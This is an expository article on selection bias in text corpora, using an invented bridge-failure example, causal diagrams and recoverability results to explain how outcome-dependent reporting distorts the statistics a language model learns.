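# Recovering population statistics from text that was written because of what happened

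## The problem and the terms needed to state it

The outcome of an event often determines whether anyone writes about it. Events counted from newspapers, case reports or accident files are therefore a sample selected partly by outcome. Statisticians call this selection bias. The same problem affects language models, which learn from such documents. The quantity of interest is usually a population statistic, meaning a frequency, a conditional frequency or an association in the whole set of units (people, bridges, studies), whether or not anyone wrote about them.

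### Ten thousand bridges

Take an invented country with 10,000 bridges. Over some period 100 of its 2,000 old bridges fail, and 80 of its 8,000 new ones.

| In the world | Failed | Sound | All | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 5.0% |
| New | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 | 1.0% |
| All | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 | 1.8% |

Someone writes up a failed bridge with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.05, whatever its age. No bridge gets more than one document. Every document is accurate, so the recorded outcome (the outcome as the document states it) is also the true one. On average the corpus then looks like this:

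| In the corpus | Failed | Sound | All | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 95 | 185 | 48.6% |
| New | 72 | 396 | 468 | 15.4% |
| All | 162 | 491 | 653 | 24.8% |

The failure rate among old bridges is 5% in the world and 48.6% in the corpus. No document is false, and increasing the corpus to ten million bridges would reduce the noise but leave the figure at 48.6%. The whole gap comes from the difference between two reporting rates. A reporting rate is the probability that a unit of a given kind gets a document. Here it is 0.9 for bridges that failed and 0.05 for bridges that did not, so the reporting ratio k is 0.9/0.05 = 18.

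The bridge numbers are made up, but real coverage can be at least as lopsided. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the articles that mentioned those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths and got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. The three outlets had much the same mix, so pooling them would not have removed the skew. The comparison with the bridges is loose because one murder can produce dozens of articles, so these figures mix the chance that a death is covered at all with the amount of coverage it gets.

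Newsworthiness is only part of the reason that text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a "reporting bias" that also arises because writers leave out what they expect readers to know already.

### What training fits

A text predictor is a model trained only to predict the text of its corpus. The usual example is a language model after pretraining and before any later tuning. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the documents, and no term in this objective refers to the world. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows that this training is maximum likelihood estimation, and that minimising the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler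 divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the corpus's distribution and the model's.

Suppose every document about an old bridge opens with the same words and ends in either "failed" or "stands". A predictor that gives "failed" the probability q has a total loss of −90 log q − 95 log(1 − q) over the 185 documents. The loss is lowest at q = 90/185 = 0.486, where it is 0.69 per document (in natural logarithms). At the true rate, q = 0.05, the loss is 1.48 per document, so training would move a model that started at the true rate toward 0.486.

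This problem differs from what is usually called hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also treats pretraining as an attempt to approximate the distribution of the training text, and it proves that well-trained models should still produce certain false statements even when that text has no errors. It adds that a model that matched an error-free training distribution exactly would make no such errors. But such a model, trained on the 653 bridge documents, would still end 48.6% of its sentences about old bridges in "failed".

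### Causal diagrams

The two tables differ because of how the documents came about, so any attempt to get from one back to the other needs a way to write that process down. A causal diagram does this with variables and arrows. An arrow means that one variable directly influences another:

```
Age → Failure
```

The arrow does not specify how strong the influence is or what form it takes. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) count this as an advantage in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, because analysts often know which variables affect which but seldom know the equation. The strong assumptions are the missing arrows, since each one rules out a direct influence.

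Missing arrows have consequences one can check in data. Suppose age harms a bridge only by way of corrosion:

```
Age → Corrosion → Failure
```

Old bridges then fail more often than new ones, but equally corroded bridges fail at the same rate whatever their age. Age and failure are conditionally independent given corrosion, meaning that once an engineer has measured a bridge's corrosion, learning its age does not change the probability of failure.

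Two arrows that meet at a variable behave the other way round. Such a variable is a collider. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, use a car that starts only if its battery is charged and its starter works:

```
Battery → Car starts ← Starter
```

Suppose a car will not start if its battery or its starter is dead, and each part is dead in one car out of ten, independently. Of 100 cars, 19 will not start: 9 with only a dead battery, 9 with only a dead starter and 1 with both. Across all 100 cars, the state of the starter carries no information about the battery. But among the 19 that will not start, the battery must be dead if the starter works, and is dead in only 1 case out of 10 if the starter is dead. A mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start would therefore find a strong negative association between two independent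 faults. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

D-separation is the rule that puts these cases together and lets one read independence off a diagram of any size. Call any chain of arrows between two variables a path, whichever way the arrows point. In the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give, a set Z of variables blocks a path if at least one of two things holds:

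- some variable on the path is in Z and sends out an arrow along the path;
- some collider on the path is outside Z, and so are all its descendants (the variables downstream of it).

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the diagram. An open path permits an association without guaranteeing one. Add floods to the corrosion story:

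```
Age → Corrosion → Failure ← Flood
```

When Z is empty, the collider Failure blocks the path, so age and flooding are independent. Looking only at failed bridges puts Failure into Z, which opens the path. Among failed bridges, those that stood in no flood are more likely to have been old than those that did. Adding Corrosion to Z closes the path again, because an arrow on the path points out of Corrosion.

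### The selection variable

Entry into the corpus can be a variable like any other. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, write S = 1 for a unit that is in the data and S = 0 for one that is not, and draw an arrow into S from whatever affects entry. For the bridges, with the several stages between an event and a stored document squeezed into one arrow:

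```
Age → Failure → S
```

Every document comes from a unit with S = 1, so counting in a corpus gives the selected distribution, P(v | S = 1), where v stands for the values of all the other variables. The world's distribution is P(v). The corpus is conditioned on S because nobody wrote about the sound bridges, not because anyone chose to condition on it.

When S has two causes it is a collider, and every count made in the corpus conditions on it. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin (2022) simulated a simple case by drawing two independent quantities and keeping a case only if their sum plus some noise passed a threshold. The two quantities were correlated in the roughly 5% of cases that remained. McMilin argues that language-model corpora contain something similar. If women's chances of getting into a source such as Wikipedia have improved over time, then date and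 gender both affect S, and they will be associated in the text even though both sexes existed in every year. Tests on models from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, using sentences that place a person of unstated gender in a given year, found correlations between the year and the predicted pronoun. McMilin could not see the training data, however, so selection is only a hypothesis consistent with these results. The older convention of writing "he" for a person of any gender might produce much the same pattern.

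The bridges have just one arrow into S, and conditioning on S still creates an association, by a less obvious route. Failure has causes besides age, and S is a descendant of Failure:

```
Age → Failure ← Bad welds
         ↓
         S
```

Suppose 5% of the bridges in each age group have bad welds. Every old bridge with bad welds fails, one in five of the new ones does, and no other bridge fails. This reproduces the failures in the first table, which are 100 old bridges and 80 of the 400 new ones with bad welds. Age and bad welds are independent in the world but not in the corpus, where 90 of the 185 old bridges (48.6%) have bad welds, compared with 88 of the 468 new ones (18.8%). Those 88 are 72 that failed and 16 of the 320 that held. Someone working from the documents would conclude that old bridges were more likely to have bad welds. Bareinboim and colleagues call the outcome in such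 a diagram a "virtual collider" because it always has other causes, even when the diagram omits them.

### Selection is not confounding

Both can produce an association between two variables when neither affects the other, and people mix them up. Confounding comes from a shared cause. Suppose the country built most of its old bridges on the coast, where salt eats the steel:

```
Age ← Coast → Failure
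```

Old bridges would then fail more often even if age did no harm. We can remove this confounding by conditioning on the shared cause, comparing coastal bridges with coastal bridges and inland with inland. But conditioning on a collider creates bias, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out, and someone who has only the corpus cannot avoid conditioning on S, because the bridges with S = 0 left no documents. Bareinboim and colleagues note that assigning a treatment at random removes confounding but not selection bias, since the people who do well may still be the ones who report back.

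Selection changes a population statistic, while confounding affects only its causal interpretation. If five percent of old bridges fail, that figure is an accurate description whether age or salt causes the failures.

According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, descriptive epidemiologists have traditionally used "selection bias" for any systematic error in drawing a representative sample, while in causal inference it means a kind of collider bias. The bridge corpus has both the first problem, which inflates its failure rate, and the second, which creates a spurious link between age and welding. Chen and colleagues add that researchers who work with potential outcomes (a rival notation for causal questions) tend to group selection and confounding together, whereas diagrams can distinguish them.

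### Two kinds of "selection diagram"

One more term needs care. Pearl and Bareinboim introduced "selection diagrams" for the problem of carrying a finding from one population to another, for instance from a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. Their S marks the places where the two populations differ, and its arrows point outward:

```
S → Age → Outcome
```

They expressly set aside differences that arise from the sampling method. Other authors use the same name for a diagram with a node for entry into the sample. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022), for example, applies it to language-model datasets. Hünermund and Bareinboim use the name in both senses in one paper and distinguish them in a footnote. An S for differences between populations sends arrows out, while an S for entry into a sample only receives them. In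 every diagram from here on, S stands for entry into the corpus and only receives arrows.

### The two questions

The problem is to determine which population statistics the selected distribution fixes, given the assumptions in the diagram. A statistic that it fixes uniquely is recoverable ("s-recoverable" in the literature). Some statistics are recoverable. The corpus can't be used directly to estimate how often old bridges fail, but it gives the correct share of failed bridges that are old, which is 100 out of 180 in the world and 90 out of 162 in the corpus, or 55.6% in both. The shares agree because Failure d-separates Age from S, so among failed bridges, old and new ones were equally likely to have a document.

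*Which of those statistics could a text predictor learn?* An analyst who recovers a number from the 653 documents also uses the diagram. The predictor has only the documents and a training objective that rewards matching them, and neither indicates that 55.6% describes the bridges while 48.6% describes who chose to write.

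## Drawing how a document comes to exist

In the bridge diagram, a single arrow from Failure to S represents every step between a collapse and a stored file. Somebody notices the bridge, somebody writes about it, a publisher prints the piece, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) fetches it, and a filter keeps or discards it. Different things affect each step, and they are easiest to find if you draw the steps separately first and merge them afterwards.

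### The unit and the stages

The unit is whatever is counted in the denominator of the population statistic. For the failure rate of old bridges, the unit is a bridge, whether or not anyone wrote about it. If the unit were a document, a bridge with no document would not be a unit, and no unit could have S = 0.

Next comes a list of the stages, with the things that affect each one. The reporting rates of 0.9 and 0.05 might break down like this:

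| Stage | What affects it | Failed bridges that pass | Sound bridges that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the bridge's condition | Failure, traffic | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Someone writes about it | Failure | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| A publisher prints it | Failure | 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| A crawler fetches it | The website | 9/10 | 9/10 | 1 |
| A filter keeps it | Length of the text | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
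| All stages | | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 |

Each rate applies to the bridges that passed the previous stage, so both the rates and the ratios multiply down the columns. No single stage favours failures by more than three to one, but the reporting ratio k is 18.

An arrow goes into a stage from anything that could change a bridge's chance of passing that stage while everything else stayed the same. Arrows run from failure to the first three stages, but not to the crawler stage, which bridges that failed and bridges that didn't are equally likely to pass. Failure affects the chance of passing the filter indirectly, through text length, because reports of collapses are longer than inspection notes and this filter drops short texts. In doubtful cases it is safer to draw the arrow, since leaving it out is the stronger assumption.

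### Merging the stages into one S

A bridge is in the corpus only if it passed every stage, so S equals 1 exactly when all the stage variables do. Chen and colleagues prove that one yes/no variable with no outgoing arrows can replace any number of selection variables, and that the order in which one conditions on them makes no difference to the resulting distributions. Some stages have effects of their own. A critical article about a bridge may lead the owner to repair it, for example. Such a stage stays in the diagram as an ordinary variable, and S gets a separate node:

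```
Failure → Written up → S
              ↓
         Later repair
```

Selection stages can always be merged into one, but the merged diagram can hide an independence. Suppose failure and traffic affect whether anyone notices a bridge, while the website and the language of the text affect whether a crawler fetches it, and these four causes are independent in the world. With two separate stages, the diagram implies that failure and language remain independent in the corpus. A single S with four incoming arrows no longer implies this, although it is still true. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes when merging loses no information about dependence. If every pair of the variables already affects some selection stage in common, one S that requires all the criteria gives the same pattern of dependence. Stages with the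 same causes can therefore be merged, but stages with different causes are worth keeping separate if a later step of the analysis needs the independence.

### Attributes that a document leaves out

Textbook selection removes whole units. Text also removes single values, because a report about a bridge may not mention its welds. The document is still in the corpus, so S cannot represent the omission. A mention indicator R does this, with R = 1 when an existing document states the attribute and R = 0 when it does not:

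```
Bad welds → Failure → S
    ↓
    R
```

In the world, 5% of bridges have bad welds. In the corpus, 178 of the 653 documents are about such bridges, or 27.3%. Suppose writers mention the welds in half of the documents about badly welded bridges and in 4% of the others. Then 89 documents report bad welds and 19 report good ones, so the share with bad welds among documents that mention welds is 82.4%. Selection into the corpus (S) and reporting of the welds (R) each raise the share. An analyst can count the documents with R = 0, but not the bridges with S = 0, because those bridges left no documents in the corpus. Whether the analyst can recover the omitted values depends on which arrows enter R.

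Omission in real text is far from random. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) reports that "was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times in Google's counts of short phrases from about a trillion words of web text. These counts are crude, since "it was late" may just mean that it was night. But the paper also reports results from Knext, a program that parses sentences and extracts general claims about the world. From a separate collection of texts, Knext extracted 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and 14 of the claim that a person may be on time.

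Their crash figures can be compared with actual frequencies. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed once every 122,209 miles travelled and planes once every 79.7 million. Yet phrases for plane crashes were more than twice as common in the web text as phrases for motorcycle crashes (603,933 against 269,158). Dividing mentions by the number of crashes that year gives roughly 7,300 mentions per plane crash and 2.7 per motorcycle crash. Because the web pages cover more than one year, the ratio between these figures is more meaningful than either figure alone. The ratio also combines several parts of the diagram: whether a crash gets any document, how many it gets, and what those documents mention.

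Body parts isolate the mention step better, because nearly everyone has them. Knext extracted "a person may have eyes" 934,721 times and "a person may have a spleen" 1,568 times.

Gordon and Van Durme offer several hypotheses about what people leave out, and each suggests an arrow to consider drawing. People tend not to state what their readers expect, but they do state unsurprising things that readers value, such as the homes destroyed in a forest fire. They skip unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's arm. What they include also depends on genre. Gordon and Van Durme also describe a conditional version, in which one stated attribute usually implies another and writers omit the second unless it breaks the pattern. For example, a writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen is less likely to add that the person was born in Canada, but would mention a birth in Egypt.

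```
Citizenship → R (birthplace) ← Birthplace
```

The arrow from Birthplace means that the omission of a birthplace is evidence about what it is. People whose documents omit their birthplace are more likely to have the expected one, so an analyst who drops those documents will overestimate the share of Canadians born abroad.

### An experiment on mention rates

Counts like these cannot separate a writer's habits from the events the writer saw. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* by holding the events fixed. They studied image captions, looking for four kinds of information that they expected people to omit: positions ("left of"), counts, negations and relations in time ("before", "after"). They searched existing collections for keywords, then checked samples of 100 by hand to estimate how many of the hits described something visible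 in the image. They estimated that, in LAION-2B, a collection of captions scraped from the web, 0.1% of captions included positions, 1.7% counts, 0.1% negations and 0.2% relations in time.

Kamath and colleagues took 100 images from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, and asked paid annotators to caption them following one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from the COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo datasets. The researchers wrote the fourth, which explicitly asked for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

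| Kind of information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Instructions by Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Every column used the same images and every image got a caption, so the world and S stayed the same and only R changed. With 100 captions per column, chance could explain a gap of a few points but not a rise from 2 to 52. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions called for counts and positions, and the captions mostly supplied them. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the instructions to the mention indicator of each attribute they name. An accident form with a box for the weather should work the same way.

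Asking for longer text was a poor substitute. Kamath and colleagues collected 50 more captions under the COCO instructions but raised the minimum length from 8 words to 50. Positions appeared in 10 of them and counts in 25, about double the earlier rates, but negation and time appeared in none.

More data of the same kind did not help models much either. Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions, larger models and larger training sets did not improve performance on position or time, though they improved counting somewhat. Changing the mix of training data had a small effect. LLaVA-1.5 counted correctly 49.8% of the time before further training. This rose to 54.4% after training on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and to 50.7% after the same amount of training on a mix with 6.9% counting examples.

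### Several documents about one unit

So far each bridge has had at most one document. Real collapses get many. Let N be the number of documents about a bridge, with S = 1 whenever N is at least 1:

```
Failure → N → S
```

Suppose the failed bridges in the corpus have six documents each on average, and the sound ones have one each. The 90 failed old bridges then account for 540 documents and the 95 sound ones for 95, so 85% of the documents about old bridges describe a failure. Failed bridges make up 48.6% of the old bridges in the corpus and 5% of those in the world. An analyst who can tell which documents concern the same bridge can recover the 48.6% figure by counting each bridge once. Training on the documents weights each bridge by N, its number of documents, unless someone has removed the repeats.

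The 540 documents are also not independent observations, because they describe 90 bridges and reporters copy from one another, which would put arrows between the documents. Deduplication (removing near-identical texts) reduces the problem but doesn't bring N down to 1, because it keeps both reports when two reporters describe the same collapse in their own words. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists deduplication among the choices that may alter how often a fact appears in training data, and notes that developers also choose what proportion of training text to draw from books, code, forums and other sources. Giving a source extra weight has the same effect as raising N for every unit the source covers.

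### Recorded values that are wrong

A document may be mistaken about the outcome, and then the diagram needs two nodes, one for the true outcome and one for the recorded outcome. Where the error enters makes a large difference. Suppose a rumour that a bridge has failed attaches to 2% of the sound bridges, and writers respond to the rumour:

```
Failure → Recorded failure → S
```

There are 9,820 sound bridges, so about 196 acquire a false rumour, and at a reporting rate of 0.9 they produce about 177 documents. True failures produce 162. More than half of the reported failures never happened, although the error rate was only 2%. Now suppose that writers respond to the truth, and that 2% of the documents about sound bridges contain a slip:

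```
Failure → Recorded failure
   ↓
   S
```

The corpus has 491 documents about sound bridges, so about 10 of them wrongly report a failure, and these make up only about 6% of all reported failures. In the first case, selection multiplied the errors because a false report of failure was as newsworthy as a true one.

Errors can also enter when a machine reads or writes the text. Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the reverse. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a false claim like the second may come from fiction, mistaken text, or a sentence that denied it. GPT-4 wrote many of the descriptions in the LLaVA-1.5 data, and Kamath and colleagues found many there that put an object on the left when it was on the right.

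### Filters that corpus builders apply

The last stage in the table was a filter, and builders of training corpora use several. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* warns that filters for toxic language may disproportionately remove text in dialect, and filters that favour English may shift the mix of topics.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to measure what affects its scores. The filter is a classifier that scores each document after learning to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from a random sample of the web, using single words and short word sequences. They applied it to articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points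 higher than opinion pieces about food, and opinion pieces about sports scored about 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Articles from schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas also scored higher, but each of these effects was modest. For example, doubling the local home values went with a rise of about 1 point.

Accuracy had no visible effect on the scores. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference.

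The filter's only input is the text, so an event's outcome can affect this stage only by changing what the document is like:

```
Failure → Topic, length and style → Filter → S
                     ↑
                  Writer
```

If reports of collapses resemble national news more than inspection notes do, this kind of filter raises the reporting ratio, even though nobody designed it to do so. The effect of filtering is easier to measure than that of the earlier stages because the rejected documents still exist. A builder who keeps the unfiltered crawl can run the filter on documents about failed and sound bridges and compare the pass rates.

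### The corpus as the output of a camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses how to safely use a very capable model that only predicts its data. It uses a "camera" as an analogy for any operation that maps the world to a distribution of data. A language model's camera includes everything from events in the world to what people put on the internet, and then the scraping, filtering and tokenizing that produce the training corpus. S, R, N and the recorded values are ways of drawing what happens inside that camera.

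The analogy implies that a user cannot get something from such a model if it could not have entered the training data. This applies to bridges whose reporting rate is zero, such as those in a region where nobody writes about bridges. There is more hope of learning about the sound bridges in the example, because one in twenty of them has a document.

The other consequence is that a prompt conditions on an observation rather than a fact, a point Hubinger and colleagues stress. A prompt that begins "The old bridge at the mill has stood for ninety years" restricts the prediction to cases in which somebody wrote that sentence. In the diagram, the prompt fixes recorded values together with S = 1, and the true state of the bridge affects the prediction only through what the sentence implies about it. Adding a web address or a date doesn't change this, because these are also recorded values, which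 someone could have faked or mislabelled.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor of camera output needs some model of both the world and the camera. Their argument does not show whether ordinary training on a corpus can separate the two.

### A diagram for gender in training data

*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* applies this kind of drawing to actual training sources. Its diagram has a variable for access, meaning a person's chance of getting into the source at all:

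```
Date, place or forum → Access ← Gender
                          ↓
                          S
```

For Wikipedia, access means having had the resources to become notable enough for a biography. For Reddit, it means being able to take part in a forum, which may depend on how its moderators and members behave. No document records access, but S is a descendant of access, so date and gender still become associated in the corpus.

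McMilin (2022), in *Selection Induced Collider Bias*, drops the access variable and follows the path all the way to the text:

```
Sentence ← Date → S ← Gender → Pronoun
```

A sentence such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" doesn't determine the pronoun, and boys and girls were about equally common that year. If changing the year changes a model's guess, the guess depends on some association in the training text, which may come from the path through S.

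The test set had 3,000 such sentences, built from two templates, five verb forms, six stages of life, and 30 dates or 20 countries. McMilin gave them to two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, models that learn by filling in blanks, and added up the probability of the gendered words among each model's top five guesses. The predicted pronouns shifted with the date, and with the country when McMilin ordered countries by rank in the World Economic Forum's index of gender inequality. Model size made little difference. In the earlier workshop paper, the correlation between the year and the probability of female pronouns was above 0.75 in the unmodified models, about as strong as in models that McMilin had trained further on Wikipedia biographies to show how large the effect could get.

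The old convention of writing "he" for anyone explains the country result less well than the date result, because all the test sentences are in English. But a model that had learned which countries restrict women's lives might shift its pronouns for that reason, even without selection.

Comparing the two models is more informative, because RoBERTa's training data included web pages that Reddit users had linked to and BERT's did not. If selection into Reddit creates the association, forum names should shift RoBERTa's pronouns more than BERT's. They did, with BERT's slope and correlation about a fifth to a tenth of RoBERTa's. But RoBERTa also had other additional training data, and some forum topics are not themselves gender-neutral. The workshop paper calls for more robust testing.

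### When S can disappear from the diagram

Sometimes nobody knows how the selection worked, and any drawing of S would be guesswork. Chen and colleagues give a way to remove it. In the simplest case, with no unrecorded common causes in the diagram yet, one joins every pair of variables upstream of S with a two-headed arrow and then deletes S. A two-headed arrow stands for an association that may come from an unrecorded common cause, from selection, or from both. For the bridges the result is:

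```
Age → Failure
Age ↔ Failure
```

Any independence read off the new diagram holds in the selected distribution. The diagram also gives correct predictions about interventions in the selected population, as long as the interventions are on variables that were not upstream of S. Deleting S without adding the two-headed arrows can make the diagram wrong. In the example of the cars that would not start, battery and starter would be independent in the diagram, although they are dependent among the cars in the mechanic's workshop.

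But the simplified diagram describes only the documented bridges, so it can't be used to distinguish the 48.6% from the 5%. Absorbing selection is therefore legitimate when the selection defines the population of interest, such as bridges still standing in 2020. It doesn't work for selection that the analyst wants to undo, so the diagram has to keep the S for entry into the corpus.

### Drawing errors and their symptoms

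Many mistakes in a diagram show up as something odd in the data or in what the diagram implies. Chen and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis of COVID-19 deaths in China and Italy that drew an arrow from country to age because the two were associated among recorded cases. Taken literally, the arrow means assigning people to countries at random would immediately change their ages. A two-headed arrow is more sensible, since the data covered only infected people and both country and age may affect infection. This correction changes the estimate, because under the first diagram the effect of country on fatality is the difference between the two countries' overall rates, while the second diagram requires comparing people of the same age.

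Another symptom is a rule with no exceptions. Gordon and Van Durme repeat an anecdote from Douglas Lenat in which the knowledge base Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone from that period in its data was. Fame had affected who was included so strongly that it no longer varied in the data, which makes it easy to leave out of a diagram.

| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
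| Leaving out S or one of its causes | Variables with no plausible link are associated in the corpus, like age and bad welds |
| Drawing an arrow to explain an association that selection created | The arrow implies an absurd experimental result |
| Omitting a cause of selection that never varies in the corpus | The documents support a rule with no exceptions |
| Counting documents as if they were units | The estimate changes after deduplication |
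| Reading R = 0 as "no" | Nearly universal attributes, such as having a spleen, look rare |
| Treating recorded outcomes as true ones | Documents about the same unit contradict each other |
| Merging stages that have different causes | Variables that the diagram connects turn out to be independent |
| Absorbing the selection that one wants to undo | The diagram's answers are just the frequencies in the corpus |

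Zheng and colleagues study sequences in which later elements cannot influence earlier ones. They show how to tell whether an early element and a late one are associated because of selection or because the early one influences the late one. The test uses a third element that influences the late one. If the early element influences it too, the late element is a collider, and conditioning on it associates the early and third elements. If only selection links the early and late elements, conditioning on the late one blocks the path between the early and third elements. The proof requires further restrictions on how the arrows in the causal graph are arranged. Zheng and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on recordings of "Hotel California" and "Panis Angelicus", but not on text.

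Their method also assumes that every selection variable has at least two recorded causes, which excludes the diagram in which Failure alone affects S. If the documents record only age and failure, any table of counts fits that diagram exactly as well as it fits the same diagram without the arrow from Failure to S. The reason for drawing the arrow therefore has to come from knowing how newspapers and inspectors decide what to write about.

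## Testing whether the corpus alone is enough

A diagram shows what affects entry into the corpus, but it doesn't give reporting rates, which are unknown for most real corpora. An analyst can still calculate some population statistics exactly from the documents and the diagram's arrows. Others can't be recovered this way, however many documents there are. A test on the diagram determines which statistics are recoverable.

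Bareinboim and colleagues define recoverability by comparing models. A model here is a complete account of a world, with a frequency for every combination of attributes and a reporting rate for every kind of unit. A statistic is recoverable if any two models that fit the diagram and agree on the selected distribution must also agree on the statistic. For P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among units with attribute x, the condition is:

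P₁(v | S = 1) = P₂(v | S = 1) > 0 implies P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x)

A single pair of models that breaks this rule is enough to show that P(y | x) is not recoverable.

### Three worlds with the same documents

Such a pair is easy to find for the bridges. The table leaves the sound bridges unchanged and varies only how many bridges fail and how often anyone writes about a failure.

| | Original world | Twice the failures | No selection by outcome |
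|---|---|---|---|
| Old bridges that failed | 100 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Old bridges that held | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| New bridges that failed | 80 | 160 | 1,440 |
| New bridges that held | 7,920 | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| All bridges | 10,000 | 10,180 | 13,060 |
| Share of failed bridges written up | 90% | 45% | 5% |
| Share of sound bridges written up | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Documents: old failed, old sound, new failed, new sound | 90, 95, 72, 396 | 90, 95, 72, 396 | 90, 95, 72, 396 |
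| **Failure rate among old bridges** | **5.0%** | **9.5%** | **48.6%** |

All three worlds fit the diagram Age → Failure → S, because an arrow allows an influence but does not require one. They also produce the same 653 documents on average, so nothing in the documents favours 5% over 9.5%. A corpus a thousand times larger would have the same proportions, so it could not distinguish between the two figures either.

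Knowing the total number of bridges would not be enough to determine the failure rate either. A country with exactly 10,000 bridges and 360 failures would produce the same documents if writers covered 5.1% of the sound bridges instead of 5%. Every failure rate above 0% and below 100% fits the corpus for some reporting ratio k, because the odds of failure among old bridges are 90 to 95 in the documents, and the odds in the world are that figure divided by k, which can be any positive number.

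### The test

Bareinboim and colleagues' Theorem 1 replaces the search for such pairs with one check. P(y | x) is recoverable without external data if and only if Y is independent of S given X, which one can check on the diagram using d-separation.

The "if" half is simple. Suppose X blocks every path between Y and S. Then, for a unit whose x we know, learning that it has a document does not change the probability of y:

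P(y | x) = P(y | x, S = 1)

The right-hand side is a frequency in the corpus, so the analyst only has to count.

The "only if" half of Theorem 1 is the surprising one. If the independence fails, no method recovers P(y | x) unless the analyst adds assumptions that are not in the diagram. In causal inference, by contrast, an effect can sometimes be computed with another formula when the usual adjustment for shared causes is unavailable.

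The proof starts from the smallest diagram that fails, X → Y → S, which is Lemma 1 in the paper. For any world with selection on the outcome, we can build a second world in which entry is random and the whole population has the same distribution as the first world's corpus. The two worlds then have the same selected distribution. In the first world used by Bareinboim and colleagues, half the units have the outcome regardless of x, and the reporting rate is α for units that have it and β for those that do not. The true P(y | x) is then 1/2 in the first world and α/(α + β) in the second. With the bridges' reporting rates of 0.9 and 0.05, these values would be 50% and 94.7%. The "no selection" column above comes from applying the same construction to the bridge corpus.

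The rest of the proof builds similar pairs for longer routes between Y and S. One such route is a chain, in which the outcome affects entry through a series of other variables. In the proof's example, each variable added to the chain shrinks the gap between the true and the selected figure to about a fifth of its size, but the gap never reaches zero. The theorem therefore concerns exact recovery. A statistic can fail the test and still be nearly right in the corpus, but we can't tell whether it is from the diagram alone.

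### The test on small diagrams

| What affects S | Is the failure rate by age recoverable? |
|---|---|
| Age only | Yes |
| Failure only | No |
| Age and failure | No |
| Region, which also affects age | Yes |
| Region, which also affects age, where a town's budget affects both age and failure | No |

**Selection on age.** Suppose inspectors file reports on half of the old bridges and on 5% of the new ones, whatever state they find them in:

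```
Failure ← Age → S
```

Age blocks the only path between Failure and S, so the corpus gives the correct failure rate for each age group. Of its 1,000 documents about old bridges, 50 (5%) are about failures, and of its 400 about new bridges, 4 (1%) are. But the overall failure rate in the corpus is 54 out of 1,400, or 3.9%, while the true rate is 1.8%, because old bridges are over-represented.

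**Selection on age and failure.** Adding an arrow from Age to S in the diagram Age → Failure → S doesn't make an unrecoverable statistic recoverable. The arrow allows Age to affect S but doesn't require it to, so the three worlds in the table above still fit the larger diagram. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) proves the equivalent result for experiments: if selection makes an experimental result unrecoverable, adding an arrow to the diagram never makes it recoverable. The paper's example is a drug trial that recruits 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones. Severity affects recovery, so the recovery rate in the trial differs from the rate the drug would produce among all patients.

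An analyst who is sure that failure directly affects entry into the corpus can stop drawing the causal diagram, because adding more arrows won't make the failure rate by age recoverable.

**Selection on a cause of age.** Suppose the country's north was built up first, so its bridges are older, and the south has more newspapers:

```
S ← Region → Age → Failure
```

Region affects S, but the path from S to Failure runs through Age, so conditioning on Age blocks it. Failure rates by age are again correct in the corpus.

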